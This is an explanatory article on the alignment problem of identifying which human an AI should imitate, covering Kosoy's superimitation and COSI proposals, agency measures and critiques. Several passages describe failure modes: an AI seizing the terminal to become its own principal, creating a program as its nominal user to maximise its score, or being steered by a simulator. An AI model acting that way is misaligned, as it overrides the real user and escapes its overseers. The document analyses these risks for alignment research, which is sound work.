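# User identification: choosing which human an AI should imitate

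## The problem of whom to copy and the proposal that poses it

User identification is the problem of specifying which of all the agents in the world is the particular person whose goals an AI should act on. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In some alignment proposals, the AI infers the goals of an existing agent and then pursues them itself, so nobody has to write a list of human values. An agent is any system that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan toward a goal. People are agents, and animals, other AIs and beings nobody has encountered may be too.

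The AI in these proposals has a model of the whole universe, including itself, but nothing in the model is labeled "user". A human assistant knows who the user is without further explanation, but the designers of this AI have to write a test that picks out the right agent. The test matters a great deal because the AI then uses all of its abilities to pursue the goals of whoever passes.

In an invented example, an AI starts up in a room where Ana, the person its designers mean it to imitate, sits at the terminal. There is also a dog in the room. Down the hall is Ben, an engineer who could have cancelled the project last spring but didn't. An earlier AI wrote part of the new one's code, and a mathematician who died in 1852 worked out ideas without which perhaps nobody would have built it. Next week the AI will launch a sub-agent to take over some of its work. There is also a slight chance that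 the whole scene is a simulation, run by someone who wants to steer what the AI does. All seven are agents or could be mistaken for agents. The test has to pass Ana and fail the other six without using her name.

### Superimitation

The proposal that poses this problem most explicitly comes from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents. It relies on four terms. Ana's policy is the full rule by which she acts, including what she would do in situations she will never meet. Her recorded behaviour is only a small sample of it. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could go, with higher numbers for the ways an agent prefers. A hypothesis is a candidate description of the whole universe. A prior is the weights an agent gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. In this line of work, the weights follow Occam's razor, so hypotheses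 with shorter descriptions get more weight.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) defines superimitation as a process in which one agent, the imitator, receives the policy of another, the original, and pursues the same goals significantly better than the original does.

Suppose Ana plays chess badly. A program that copies her behaviour plays the moves she would play, including the blunders. A superimitator infers that Ana wants to win, and wins games she never could. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers the reward that someone's behaviour aims at, but Kosoy notes that it usually aims only to match that person's performance, or to exceed it only by being less noisy. Such a program would play about as well as Ana does on a good day. In cooperative IRL, a human and an AI act side by side toward the human's goals, whereas a superimitator has the full policy of the person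 it imitates in advance.

Inferring a goal from a policy is difficult because any behaviour is optimal for the goal "behave exactly like this". If Ana loses her queen on move twelve, a naive inference could conclude that she wanted to lose it. Kosoy therefore penalises each candidate goal by the length of its description, which favours "win at chess" over a transcript of Ana's habits. Whether this leaves only one answer is an open question. The 2023 text conjectured that, for an idealised agent with a known prior, any two utility functions that fit its policy are equivalent in a certain local sense. Kosoy has since added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

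The definition has a second difficulty inside it. An agent presumably reveals its goals completely only if it pursues them perfectly, and a perfect original leaves the imitator nothing to improve. With an imperfect original such as Ana, the inference comes out somewhat wrong, and the error might eat up whatever the AI gains by being more capable. So the imitator needs a source of advantage, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* goes through several:

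- The imitator could have more actions and more senses than the original. But then the AI might secure the apparent experience of Ana enjoying herself, which is very different from Ana enjoying herself.
- The two could act in parallel, with the imitator observing everything the original observes and does. Kosoy objects that this amounts to an experience machine, a device that supplies experiences in place of the things themselves, and that it is unclear how to build an imitator that can fully observe a person.
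- The imitator could have better computing hardware, so that it runs computations faster than the original or runs ones the original can't run at all.

Kosoy prefers the last option because she wants the AI to exceed the human in something like "cognitive power" and not only in its inputs and outputs. This option depends on her theory of metacognitive agents, which treats running a computation as one of the things an agent can do. Reviewing her text later, she called that theory increasingly important and said an in-depth analysis was still pending.

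All of this assumes that Ana has a utility function. Many people object that humans don't have one, and *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a later post critical of several such proposals, adds that humans do not perfectly match any mathematical object of reasonable size. Kosoy answers that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for Ana is already using a model in which Ana has more or less definite values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astrophysicists use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison seems to justify using the model, but it does less to show that the model is precise enough to build on. Astrophysicists know roughly how much error they can tolerate, but nobody knows how wrong an inferred utility function can be before a very capable AI does damage with it.

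### Pointing at a person

Superimitation starts from the original's policy, but nobody can simply give the AI Ana's policy, which includes what she would have done in other situations. Cameras record only what she does. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary between Ana and her environment. Her inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the surface of the brain or of the cortex alone. Her inner monologue might or might not count among them.

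Even with the boundary settled, the designers still have to direct the AI to it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a person whose muscles connect to sensors that send signals to the AI. The AI could learn a pointer to the muscles, so that "the user" is whatever moves them, or a pointer to the sensors, so that "the user" is whatever drives them. Both readings fit the signals equally well. While the wires stay in place, they pick out the same agent, so more data of the same sort can't separate them. They differ if somebody disconnects Ana and drives the sensors directly. Under the sensor reading, whoever does that becomes the user, and the AI may be the one best placed to do it.

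*The hard core of alignment* describes a version of this problem in which the AI's principal, the person it should serve, is defined as the agent with access to a certain terminal. The AI can then seize the terminal and become its own principal. The post sums up the demand for an exact definition with the challenge "write me a formula for your favorite human please".

The post rejects the idea that training could stand in for a formula here, as it does for cat detectors. A trained detector fails on pictures unlike its training pictures, and an engineer with access to the model can quickly find ordinary-looking pictures that fool it. Normally people fix such failures by deploying the system, seeing what goes wrong and training again. But learning a person's preferences probably takes an AI that is already competent enough to explore and interact, and an AI that competent can also interfere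 with its own correction. So it has to learn the pointer early and robustly, which is what current methods do worst. The post compares this with mind uploading, where a technician aims a scanner at Ana's head, the most compact way anyone knows to specify her preferences. But brain scanning is apparently decades behind AI, so the aiming has to happen by other means.

Kosoy is more hopeful, because she thinks "agent" and "values" are natural concepts with a fairly simple core. If she is right, "find this other agent and work out what it values" has a much shorter specification than the values themselves. Both sides accept that nobody can write down Ana's values directly, but they disagree about whether "the agent Ana" has a short, exact description. No one has produced such a description or shown that none exists.

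Kosoy's approach changes what the AI's hypotheses are about. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, a hypothesis relates the agent's own actions to its own observations. Ana appears only as a pattern in the camera feed, which is why the person and the sensor look alike to the AI. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that cover both physical states and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. Ana is treated as a program that the universe runs, whether or not she has a sensor attached, and a separate test of agency distinguishes programs like hers from other programs.

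This would also deal with the missing counterfactuals, since a program has an output even for inputs it never receives. Kosoy says she doesn't know how the solution would turn out in practice for humans.

### The 2023 specification

The passage on user identification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is only a few paragraphs long. It begins by ruling out agents the AI should not imitate, namely its own descendants, other AIs, aliens and animals. Kosoy is less firm about people who lived in the past, saying only that "we don't necessarily want" the AI to superimitate them. In the invented scene, these exclusions remove the sub-agent, the earlier AI and the dog, and probably the mathematician.

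They do not remove Ben, who is human, alive, and not a descendant of the AI. The simulator isn't on the list by name either, though it might count as an alien or an AI. Kosoy excludes Ben with a further assumption, introduced as a simplification, that the AI should imitate exactly one human, the user. She leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader". She proposes to identify the user by cause and effect. The AI starts running in a room with the user, each can observe much of what the other does, and the loop of influence between them is shorter and tighter than any between the AI and another agent. The AI also superimitates only the part of the user's life before it began to influence her, so that it gains nothing by changing her.

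The whole protocol then runs as follows. For each hypothesis in the prior:

1. Identify all the agents.
2. Identify which of them is the user.
3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

Finally, choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, where each hypothesis counts the utility of its own user.

With ordinary probabilities, which Kosoy's framework generalises, the quantity to maximise looks like this:

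score(π) = Σₕ P(h) · E[Uₕ | h, π]

Here π is a policy the AI could follow, P(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h, and Uₕ is the utility function of whoever counts as the user if h is true. Because the utility function depends on h, the AI identifies a user under each hypothesis and adds up the results, without ever settling on one user.

Suppose the AI gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis in which Ana is the user and 0.1 to one in which the test has picked the simulator. One policy yields 10 for Ana and nothing for the simulator, so it scores 9. Another yields 8 for Ana and 50 for the simulator, so it scores 7.2 + 5 = 12.2. The AI chooses the second, and Ana gets 8 instead of 10 because of a simulator that probably doesn't exist. The numbers are made up, and a rule that put all utility functions on a common scale would change them, but the example shows how picking out the wrong agent in an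 unlikely hypothesis can still leave the user worse off.

Kosoy herself doubts that a plain sum is the best way to combine the hypotheses, because it doesn't facilitate acausal trade, meaning deals between agents who have no contact with each other. She suggests that the AI also infer each possible user's prior and then run Nash bargaining among all the possible users. Nash bargaining selects the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, which here is the policy the simple version chose. Multiplying one party's utilities by a hundred doesn't change which option is selected for a given fallback, though it can change the fallback.

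The proposal specifies the function that the AI should optimise, but it doesn't include an algorithm. Kosoy hopes that some feasible procedure can approximate that function, though nobody knows the details yet.

By her criterion, an AI is aligned if it optimises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. Identifying either the utility function or the beliefs requires first identifying the user. An AI that served Ben flawlessly would meet the criterion with Ben as the user.

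### From PreDCA to COSI

In Kosoy's first version of the proposal, from 2022, the AI could serve more than one person. That version was called PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. In the invented scene, the precursors are Ana, Ben, the earlier AI, quite possibly the mathematician, and the dog if it ever had the chance to wreck the hardware. The AI was to find all the precursors in each hypothesis, decide which were human, and follow an aggregate of their utility functions. It would therefore have served Ben as well as Ana, and quite possibly the mathematician, who died in 1852.

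PreDCA also had a filter against simulators. The AI rejected any hypothesis containing a precursor that was definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because the hypothesis was probably a malign simulation. In notes on the same proposal, Kosoy wrote that it could be useful to assist the user specifically rather than any human who ever lived, "and maybe some hominids", and sketched a way to pick the precursor nearest to the AI.

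By 2023 that refinement had become the main version of the proposal, under the name Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* drops the filter for simulators and relies instead on a conjecture that two agents of the right kind, in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will come to similar beliefs. If so, the AI would not believe a simulation story that Ana would reject. The conjecture is informal, and it applies to Ana only if she is an agent of the right kind, which Kosoy calls unclear.

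Kosoy has since renamed the proposal Computational Superimitation (COSI). Its underlying framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is now called Formal Computational Realism. The 2023 framework constrained values with the monotonicity principle, which would have made the AI ignore any wish of Ana's that certain computations not run. This is a serious defect if one of those computations is somebody suffering. Kosoy described it as by far the biggest issue with the framework, and she now reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

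In 2026 COSI is still informal. Kosoy's 2023 plan was to develop a toy model, rigorous but with wildly unrealistic assumptions, then a semi-realistic model, and only then an implementation. She placed the proposal at the stage before the toy model. She also ranked work on it below the general theory of agents until that theory is much further along. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of herself and Alex Appel. Her grant application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought money for a third researcher but raised none, though the group had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year. Its three focus areas are how learners exploit structure in the world that is built up from parts, metacognitive agents, and interactions among several agents. User identification is not among them, and the application describes superimitation as "one candidate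 approach" to alignment.

*The hard core of alignment* raises a concern about COSI, even though the proposal may seem remote at this stage. It notes that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and it expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

Kosoy replied that she does hope to see a superintelligence built on COSI or a successor, once four conditions hold. First, the theory must be much more developed. Second, researchers must have validated the assumptions in theory, by reducing them to a simple core, working out what they imply, and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Third, they must have validated the assumptions in practice, on scaled-down models examined with interpretability tools derived from the theory.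 Fourth, waiting for stronger validation must have become infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. She added that CORAL welcomes criticism and would support a global moratorium that also bound CORAL. Without a moratorium, the group does not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

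As written, these terms are stricter than those most AI developers set themselves. But they don't specify how much validation is enough, and if few outsiders can follow the assumptions, that decision will be left mostly to the people who wrote them.

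## Finding the agents among which to choose

Before the AI can look for Ana, it needs a list of all the agents that exist if a given hypothesis is true. Kosoy wants to produce the list with an "agent detector" that combines the bridge transform, which finds the running programs, with an agency measure, which scores them. The bridge transform has an exact definition and proven properties. The agency measure has a formula, which Kosoy thinks is close to right but expects to revise. Kosoy has so far only suggested that the two should fit together to form the detector.

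### Which programs the universe runs

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs. They call a complete assignment of outputs to programs a computational universe. Only one assignment is true, but the AI doesn't know all of it, just as most people don't know the hundredth digit of pi. The belief also connects program outputs to physical states. For instance, it might include that if a certain program outputs 7, the calculator on Ana's desk shows a 7.

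The bridge transform adds one variable to this joint belief. The variable is a set of computational universes, containing the true one and others that the physical state does not distinguish from it.

Suppose there are only two programs, A and B, and each outputs 0 or 1. There are then four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A lamp in the room shows A's output, which is 1, and nothing depends on B. The set is then {10, 11}. A's output is the same in both members and B's is not, so the universe runs A, and nothing indicates that it runs B. If the set were {00, 11}, the world would contain a record that the two outputs match, but not of what they are. Kosoy and Appel point out that a plain list of running programs is too crude for cases like this.

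The definition allows a set only if any member could replace the true computational universe and the combination would still be possible under the original hypothesis. In other words, the AI checks whether the world would look different if a given program had a different output. If it would, something in the world is running that program.

The answer can come in degrees. Suppose the lamp is unreliable, showing green 90 percent of the time when the program outputs 1 and 20 percent of the time when it outputs 0. Whatever the program outputs, the chance of green is at least 20 percent and the chance of red is at least 10 percent. That shared 30 percent could come about without the program, while the other 70 percent depends on its output. So the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any single program with two outputs, this upper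 bound is one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two cases.

The words "at most" matter because the transform gives bounds on one side only. It can establish that a program is running, but it can't rule any program out. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world could always turn up small features that depend on further computations. The monotonicity principle, which caused so much trouble for the 2023 version of the proposal, comes from this one-sidedness. The list of agents is affected too, since the AI can establish that a universe contains Ana but can't rule out that it also contains a simulator. "Identify all the agents" presumably has to mean all the agents that the hypothesis implies exist.

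The method also requires hypotheses that include Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty with no probabilities attached, about what programs output. With ordinary probabilities, Kosoy says, the transform breaks down and gives the result that more or less every program is always running. An AI that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't evaluate how the world would look if it were 5. The framework therefore uses infra-Bayesian mathematics, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them.

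Ana is a much larger program than the one behind the lamp. Her program takes everything she has seen and done and returns her next action. If it had returned a different action a moment ago, she would have typed a different word, so the universe is running it on the inputs she has actually had.

The AI also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately. Kosoy and Appel give a small example of what happens otherwise. In one hypothesis a physical switch copies a program's output, and in another the switch shows the opposite. The universe is running the program in both cases. But if the AI mixes the two hypotheses equally before it applies the transform, it can't infer the output from the switch's position, and the universe no longer appears to be running the program.

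All of these results are for finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel say that most of the definition's justification comes from its "pleasing mathematical properties", but one of those, continuity, fails in its ordinary form when the sets are infinite. This work also doesn't provide a procedure that a computer could use to find the agents in a real room.

### Measuring agency in bits

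A universe that runs Ana's program also runs a great many programs that aren't agents, such as the ones in the calculator. To separate them, Kosoy starts from the idea that an agent is good at something. Take a program G and a utility function U, and draw policies at random. If very few of them do as well as G by the standard of U, then G is good at pursuing U:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G by U]

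Each halving of that probability adds one bit. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, the score is 10 bits.

This formula alone would make everything an agent, since a table is unbeatable at being exactly that table. So the 2022 version of the proposal subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

agency(G) = the maximum over all U of [g(G | U) − K(U)]

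The table below works this out for a rock, a thermostat and Ana. All the figures are invented.

| System | Goal tried | g, in bits | K(U), in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Stay where you are | 8 | 15 | −7 |
| Thermostat | Keep the room near 20°C | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Ana | Her actual goals | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Ana | Do exactly what Ana does | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | about 0 |

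The rock stays put perfectly, but so does about one random policy in 256, because "do nothing" is such a simple rule. Its success therefore counts for only about 8 bits, fewer than it takes to describe the goal, so the rock scores below zero. The thermostat scores slightly above zero, because only about one policy in a trillion keeps the room as close to 20 degrees. Ana's goals take 50,000 bits to describe and account for a million bits of competence. The last row shows a contrived goal of a kind that can be constructed for any system. It fits her perfectly but gains nothing, because describing it requires describing her whole policy.

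Every system can score about zero, either with a contrived goal like that or with a goal that values all outcomes equally. Agents are the systems that score well above zero.

The same quantity also indicates which goal an agent probably has. In the 2022 version, the probability of a utility function is proportional to 2 raised to the power g(G | U) − K(U), so a goal that scores 10 bits more than another is about a thousand times as likely. Kosoy called this formula her best guess after thinking about it briefly, and said she was far from confident that it was correct.

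The results depend heavily on how the AI draws its random policies. In the table, simpler policies are more likely, as Kosoy and Appel recommend. If instead every sequence of actions were equally likely, and the rock could either move or stay at each of 1,000 moments, only one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would keep it still throughout. The rock would score 1,000 bits for staying still, minus 15 for the goal, and count as a far better agent than the thermostat. Similarly, if Ana made 100 million yes-or-no choices in her life, the goal "do exactly what Ana does" would score 100 million bits, minus 10 million for the goal, and easily outscore her real goals.

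*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a revised measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). For a policy π it is:

g(π) = the maximum over U and M of [the smallest K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here π′ ranges over all policies that do at least as well as π by U, and M is a programming language. M represents the agent's prior because it determines which hypotheses count as simple. ADAM looks for the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent's, whereas the earlier formula measures how common such policies are. ADAM infers the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. The two approaches are closely related because sampling policies weighted by simplicity picks a policy of length n with probability at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Whether they always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

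A policy's ADAM score can never be much higher than the length of its description. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to the policy's agency. A machine with n internal states can score at most on the order of n log n bits, so a two-state thermostat scores very low.

These formulas all have a serious problem when applied to a person. If computing power were unlimited, a short program could take Ana's goals, try every possible plan and follow the best one. It would do at least as well as Ana and be only slightly longer than the description of her goals. Because such a simple program could match her, her score would fall to nearly nothing. The table avoids this by implicitly assuming that the random policies have limited computing power. Kosoy acknowledges the general problem, writing that ADAM inherits the faults of AIXI, which has unlimited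 computing power, and that it will eventually need a measure of complexity suited to feasible computation. Finding one is among the main unsolved problems of her research programme.

### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal at all

A well-known argument holds that no amount of watching Ana could reveal what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

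They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Ana might want to win at chess, to lose, or to achieve something unrelated to chess, and in each case some planner would make her play exactly as she does. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her complete policy. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI then does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

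The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which would prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this fails too, and they give three absurd pairs that are about as simple as a pair can be:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner outputs her policy regardless.
- Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
- Ana wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

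Anyone can compute Ana's policy from a pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. If the policy takes 10 million bits, the absurd pairs might take 10 million and fifty. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair, which captures people's judgements about what Ana wants and where she goes wrong, takes more bits than the absurd ones.

Another pair reverses everything Ana wants in the sensible account and gives her a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. This describes a woman who wants to lose at chess and is bad at losing. She makes exactly the same moves, and her description is only a few bits longer. An AI that picked this version would try to make the real Ana miserable, because it would take her goals to be the opposite of what they are.

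The simplicity part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. It depends on the language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the claim is false for some languages. They limit it to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can be enough. Both approaches penalise complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest complete account of Ana's policy, so an account that copies out the policy does very well. Kosoy instead looks for a short goal that Ana is remarkably good at achieving, and the absurd pairs all fail that test. If Ana wants nothing, every policy does as well as hers, so g is zero. If she wants to do exactly what she does, the length of the goal's description cancels the gain. If she wants to lose at chess, nearly every random policy does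 better than she does, so g is again about zero, and the penalty for describing the goal still applies.

This works because the formula assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. Nobody can infer that assumption from Ana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and conclude that any method needs some. Kosoy's formula is consistent with their theorem, because Kosoy proposes one such assumption. It is short and hard to object to, and the disagreement is about whether it is enough.

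It may not be enough if Ana's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose she tires after move forty and accepts draws in positions she could win. The goal "win" might take 100 bits to specify and earn her 1,000, for a score of 900. The goal "win, but after move forty a draw is just as good" might take 115 bits and earn her 1,030, because she plays better by that standard, for a score of 915. By the probability formula, the AI would consider the second goal about 33,000 times as likely (2¹⁵) and would then secure draws for her with superhuman skill. Armstrong and Mindermann have this kind of case in mind when they stress that people depart from rationality systematically, not just at random.

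Kosoy answers that people's irrational behaviour comes mostly from limited computation, limited information or noise, and that people tend to change it once they learn about it. Ana's policy includes what she would do if someone told her about her habit after move forty. If she would then play on for the win, that counts against the idea that she likes draws. This is a good reason to work with a whole policy rather than a recording of past games. But it is unclear how much weight such cases would carry in the formula, and people surely keep some biases even after hearing about them.

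Nobody has proved that the formula gives a single answer, even for a perfect agent. Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture, which is false as stated, covered only the easiest case, an agent that behaves exactly as AIXI would. Under the conjecture, any two utility functions u and v that fit such an agent would be locally equivalent. This means that for each complete history of the agent's life, there are constants α > 0 and β such that u = αv + β on all histories that agree with it for long enough. The constants could differ between very different histories, but the agent's preferences between nearby futures would be fixed. Had the conjecture been true, it would still not have covered an imperfect agent like Ana.

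Beliefs make the inference harder still. Suppose Ana refuses to fly. She may put the chance of a crash at one in a thousand and its utility at minus 1,000, or the chance at one in ten thousand and the utility at minus 10,000. The product is the same in both cases, and so is her behaviour. Kosoy notes that when both the prior and the utility function are unknown, it makes sense to try to recover only their product. But the simple version of COSI takes the utility function from Ana and the probabilities from the AI's own prior, so it would treat these two Anas quite differently unless the AI's prior happened to be close to hers.

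Kosoy has said she would like a theorem showing that the long-run behaviour of the utility function is nearly unambiguous when an agent scores very high. She would also like one showing that a better-equipped AI that infers an agent's goals and pursues them gets better results for that agent than the agent could get for itself. In the 2023 text she lists a few properties of ADAM that are easy to check and writes that she doesn't know much else about it.

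### Where an agent ends and what counts as one

The formulas score a program with definite inputs and outputs, so the designers still have to choose where to draw Ana's boundary, and their choice affects what the AI takes her to want. A craving for a cigarette is part of her if the boundary encloses her whole body. If it encloses only her cortex, the craving is an input from outside her, and an AI might conclude that she would be happy to be rid of it.

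Ana's inner speech raises the same question. If she writes a polite email to her boss while thinking of resigning, an outer boundary includes only the email. Kosoy suspects that a version of ADAM built for metacognitive agents would treat some of a person's inner life as input and output. Such an agent's policy covers what it chooses to compute as well as what it does, and Kosoy says it could be taken to reflect the agent's "conscious thoughts". This policy would give the AI much more evidence about Ana than her visible behaviour does, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply, because it holds for any kind of policy.

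To use this version, the AI would also have to check that the universe really carries out the thoughts it attributes to her. Otherwise it could make a simple object look intelligent by inventing thoughts for it. Kosoy proposes such a check but doubts that it is strong enough, because it doesn't show that the thoughts have any causal connection to what the agent observes.

A related choice is how to treat situations that Ana never meets. The universe runs her program only on the inputs she gets, and infinitely many programs agree with her on those inputs but differ everywhere else. The 2022 version picks whichever of these programs is most agentic. That seems risky, because a program that matches Ana's life so far and then pursues some simple goal flawlessly could well score higher than Ana does, and the AI would then imitate somebody who doesn't exist. The 2023 text suggests choosing by description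 length instead, but only as "probably" the way to do it.

The designers also have to decide what kind of agent to look for. ADAM as written is for Cartesian agents, which think of themselves as separate from the world they observe. A physicalist version would be for agents that think of themselves as one part of the universe among others. Kosoy hasn't decided which kind humans are. If they are Cartesian, the AI either needs a new design that gives the user a privileged viewpoint or has to translate the user's goals into physicalist terms. Kosoy has only an early sketch of the new design, and the translation could lose some of the goals.

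Last, the designers need a threshold for how much agency puts a program on the list, since agency comes in degrees. In the example table, a threshold of 5 bits would include the thermostat, and one of a million would exclude Ana. The range between them is wide, but the figures are invented, and nobody has calculated a score for a real person, a dog or a fly. Kosoy mentions the threshold only in a footnote, where she warns that if other agents are in the room, setting it wrongly could make the AI imitate a blend of the user and something else.

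The gap between agents and everything else might be narrow. A universe runs a huge number of programs, and if even a small fraction of them scored high by luck, they would far outnumber the real agents on the list. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that if a program generates policies at random, their average agency is no greater than about the length of that program. This would mean that randomness alone can't produce agents.

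### Experiments on finding agents

Several groups have tried to detect agents without using Kosoy's measure. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares describing a system as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which optimises a goal. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate which description is more probable given the system's behaviour. This resembles Kosoy's approach in testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a plain rule does. The paper illustrates the method with the movements of a single object in a toy gridworld, so someone had already decided which object to examine.

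*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. Ana meets this definition because she would stop pressing the light switch if it began to ring a bell, while a rock does not because it would fall the same way whatever the consequences. The definition seems well suited to people, but applying it in a real room requires changing the consequences of what people do and watching how they adjust. An AI that did this would influence Ana before identifying her, and COSI is supposed to imitate only the part of her life before that influence began.

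The most recent experiment comes closest to the task of finding an agent that nobody has pointed out. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) observes that inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from labelled records of what an agent saw and did, so somebody has already found the agent. The paper's system is meant to find the agent and work out its policy from the same raw observations. The idea comes from a theory in psychology that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The system looks for parts of the world that it can predict by assuming that something like itself is acting there.

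The researchers trained two agents in a 15 by 15 grid. One learned to collect three pieces of food, for a reward of 1 each. The other learned to reach the lower-left edge, also for a reward of 1. Both lost 0.01 per step. The researchers then started a third system from the food collector's trained network and let it watch the edge-seeker while a decoy moved randomly around the same grid. They didn't tell the system which moving object to watch or what actions the edge-seeker took.

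The system had to explain each change in the grid as an agent's choice. The researchers penalized it for departing too far from the food collector's network and for being vague about which action the agent had chosen. Afterwards they had it play the edge game. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched. They conclude that it must have distinguished the edge-seeker from the decoy, since it couldn't have learned the game from random movements.

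That inference is reasonable but indirect. The system never produces a list of agents or a score for the decoy, so the only evidence that it detected an agent is that it later played well. The paper reports no run without the food collector's network, which makes it hard to tell how much that network contributed. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a demonstration of feasibility and say they haven't tested several real agents at once, a partly hidden world, agents whose policies change, or a starting network that differs more from the agent it has to find.

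Ana's room has all of these difficulties. The dog and Ben also act with purpose, so a system that can tell purpose from random wandering would pick them out along with her. Walls hide much of what goes on, and Ana learns and changes her mind. Using the system's own network as a template could also become a handicap outside the grid. The edge-seeker had the same design as the food collector, but Ana's brain has little in common with an AI's network. A system that looks for agents like itself may find the earlier AI more easily than it finds her.

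## Ruling out descendants and the user as altered by the AI

Once the AI has a list of agents, the designers have to narrow it down to Ana. Most urgently, they have to rule out the AI's descendants, which are agents that exist because of something the AI does, such as the sub-agent it will launch next week.

An AI that may serve its descendants can choose its own user. Ana wants to finish a novel and to be rid of the pain in her knees, and both will take work. The AI could instead write a small program whose only goal is that a certain number on a disk be as large as possible, treat that program as its user, and write down a large number. COSI's rule for choosing a policy would favour this. In the score given earlier, the utility function depends only on the hypothesis h. If the AI can create its user, the utility function also depends on the AI's policy π:

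score(π) = Σₕ P(h) · E[U₍ₕ,π₎ | h, π]

A policy can then score well either by improving the world or by changing whose goals count, and the second is usually much easier.

Kosoy proposes to tell the user apart from other people by how closely the user and the AI affect each other. That standard alone would favour the created program over Ana. A program on the AI's own hardware can read every output as it appears, and the AI can read the program's entire memory, whereas Ana sees only the screen and the AI sees her only from the outside, through the camera. Kosoy noticed this problem in 2022 and wrote that the AI would still have to check for precursors, because otherwise it could create a new agent and make that agent the nominal user.

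### The precursor test

Call the AI's program G, another agent H, and a hypothesis Θ. Kosoy's definition is then:

H is a precursor of G in Θ if, for some policy σ, altering Θ so that H follows σ gives a hypothesis in which G's code never runs.

The altered hypothesis is a counterfactual. Ana actually starts the AI on Monday. In one counterfactual, she leaves it off and nobody else starts it, so its code never runs. One such policy is enough to make her a precursor, even if she would never have considered it.

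"Never" covers the whole universe, because *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying framework as the view that a thing exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere, in any way. If another firm runs the same code in another city, Ana needs a policy that stops that firm too. She may well have one, because the definition allows every sequence of movements her body can make, including one that happens to type the password to the other firm's servers. The definition therefore includes far more people than anyone would call the AI's makers. For example, it could include a cart driver in 1852 who could have prevented the AI by running over a great-great-grandparent of one of its makers.

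The bridge transform that Kosoy and Appel use can never rule out that a program runs, so "never runs" presumably has to mean that the altered hypothesis no longer implies that the AI runs. Kosoy doesn't discuss this, and she explicitly puts off cases where H exists only with some probability.

Here is the test applied to everyone in the invented scene:

| Agent | How it could have kept the AI from ever running | Precursor? |
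|---|---|---|
| Ana | Leave it switched off | Yes |
| Ben | Cancel the project last spring | Yes |
| The dog | Wreck the only machine that held the code | Yes, if it ever had the chance |
| The earlier AI | Write different code | Yes |
| The mathematician | Keep the ideas private | Probably |
| The sub-agent | No way | No |
| The simulator | Never start the simulation | Yes, in the hypotheses that include it |

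The earlier AI passes the test because G is one exact program, and different code would have made a different AI. Of the six agents the designers want to exclude, the test reliably removes only the sub-agent.

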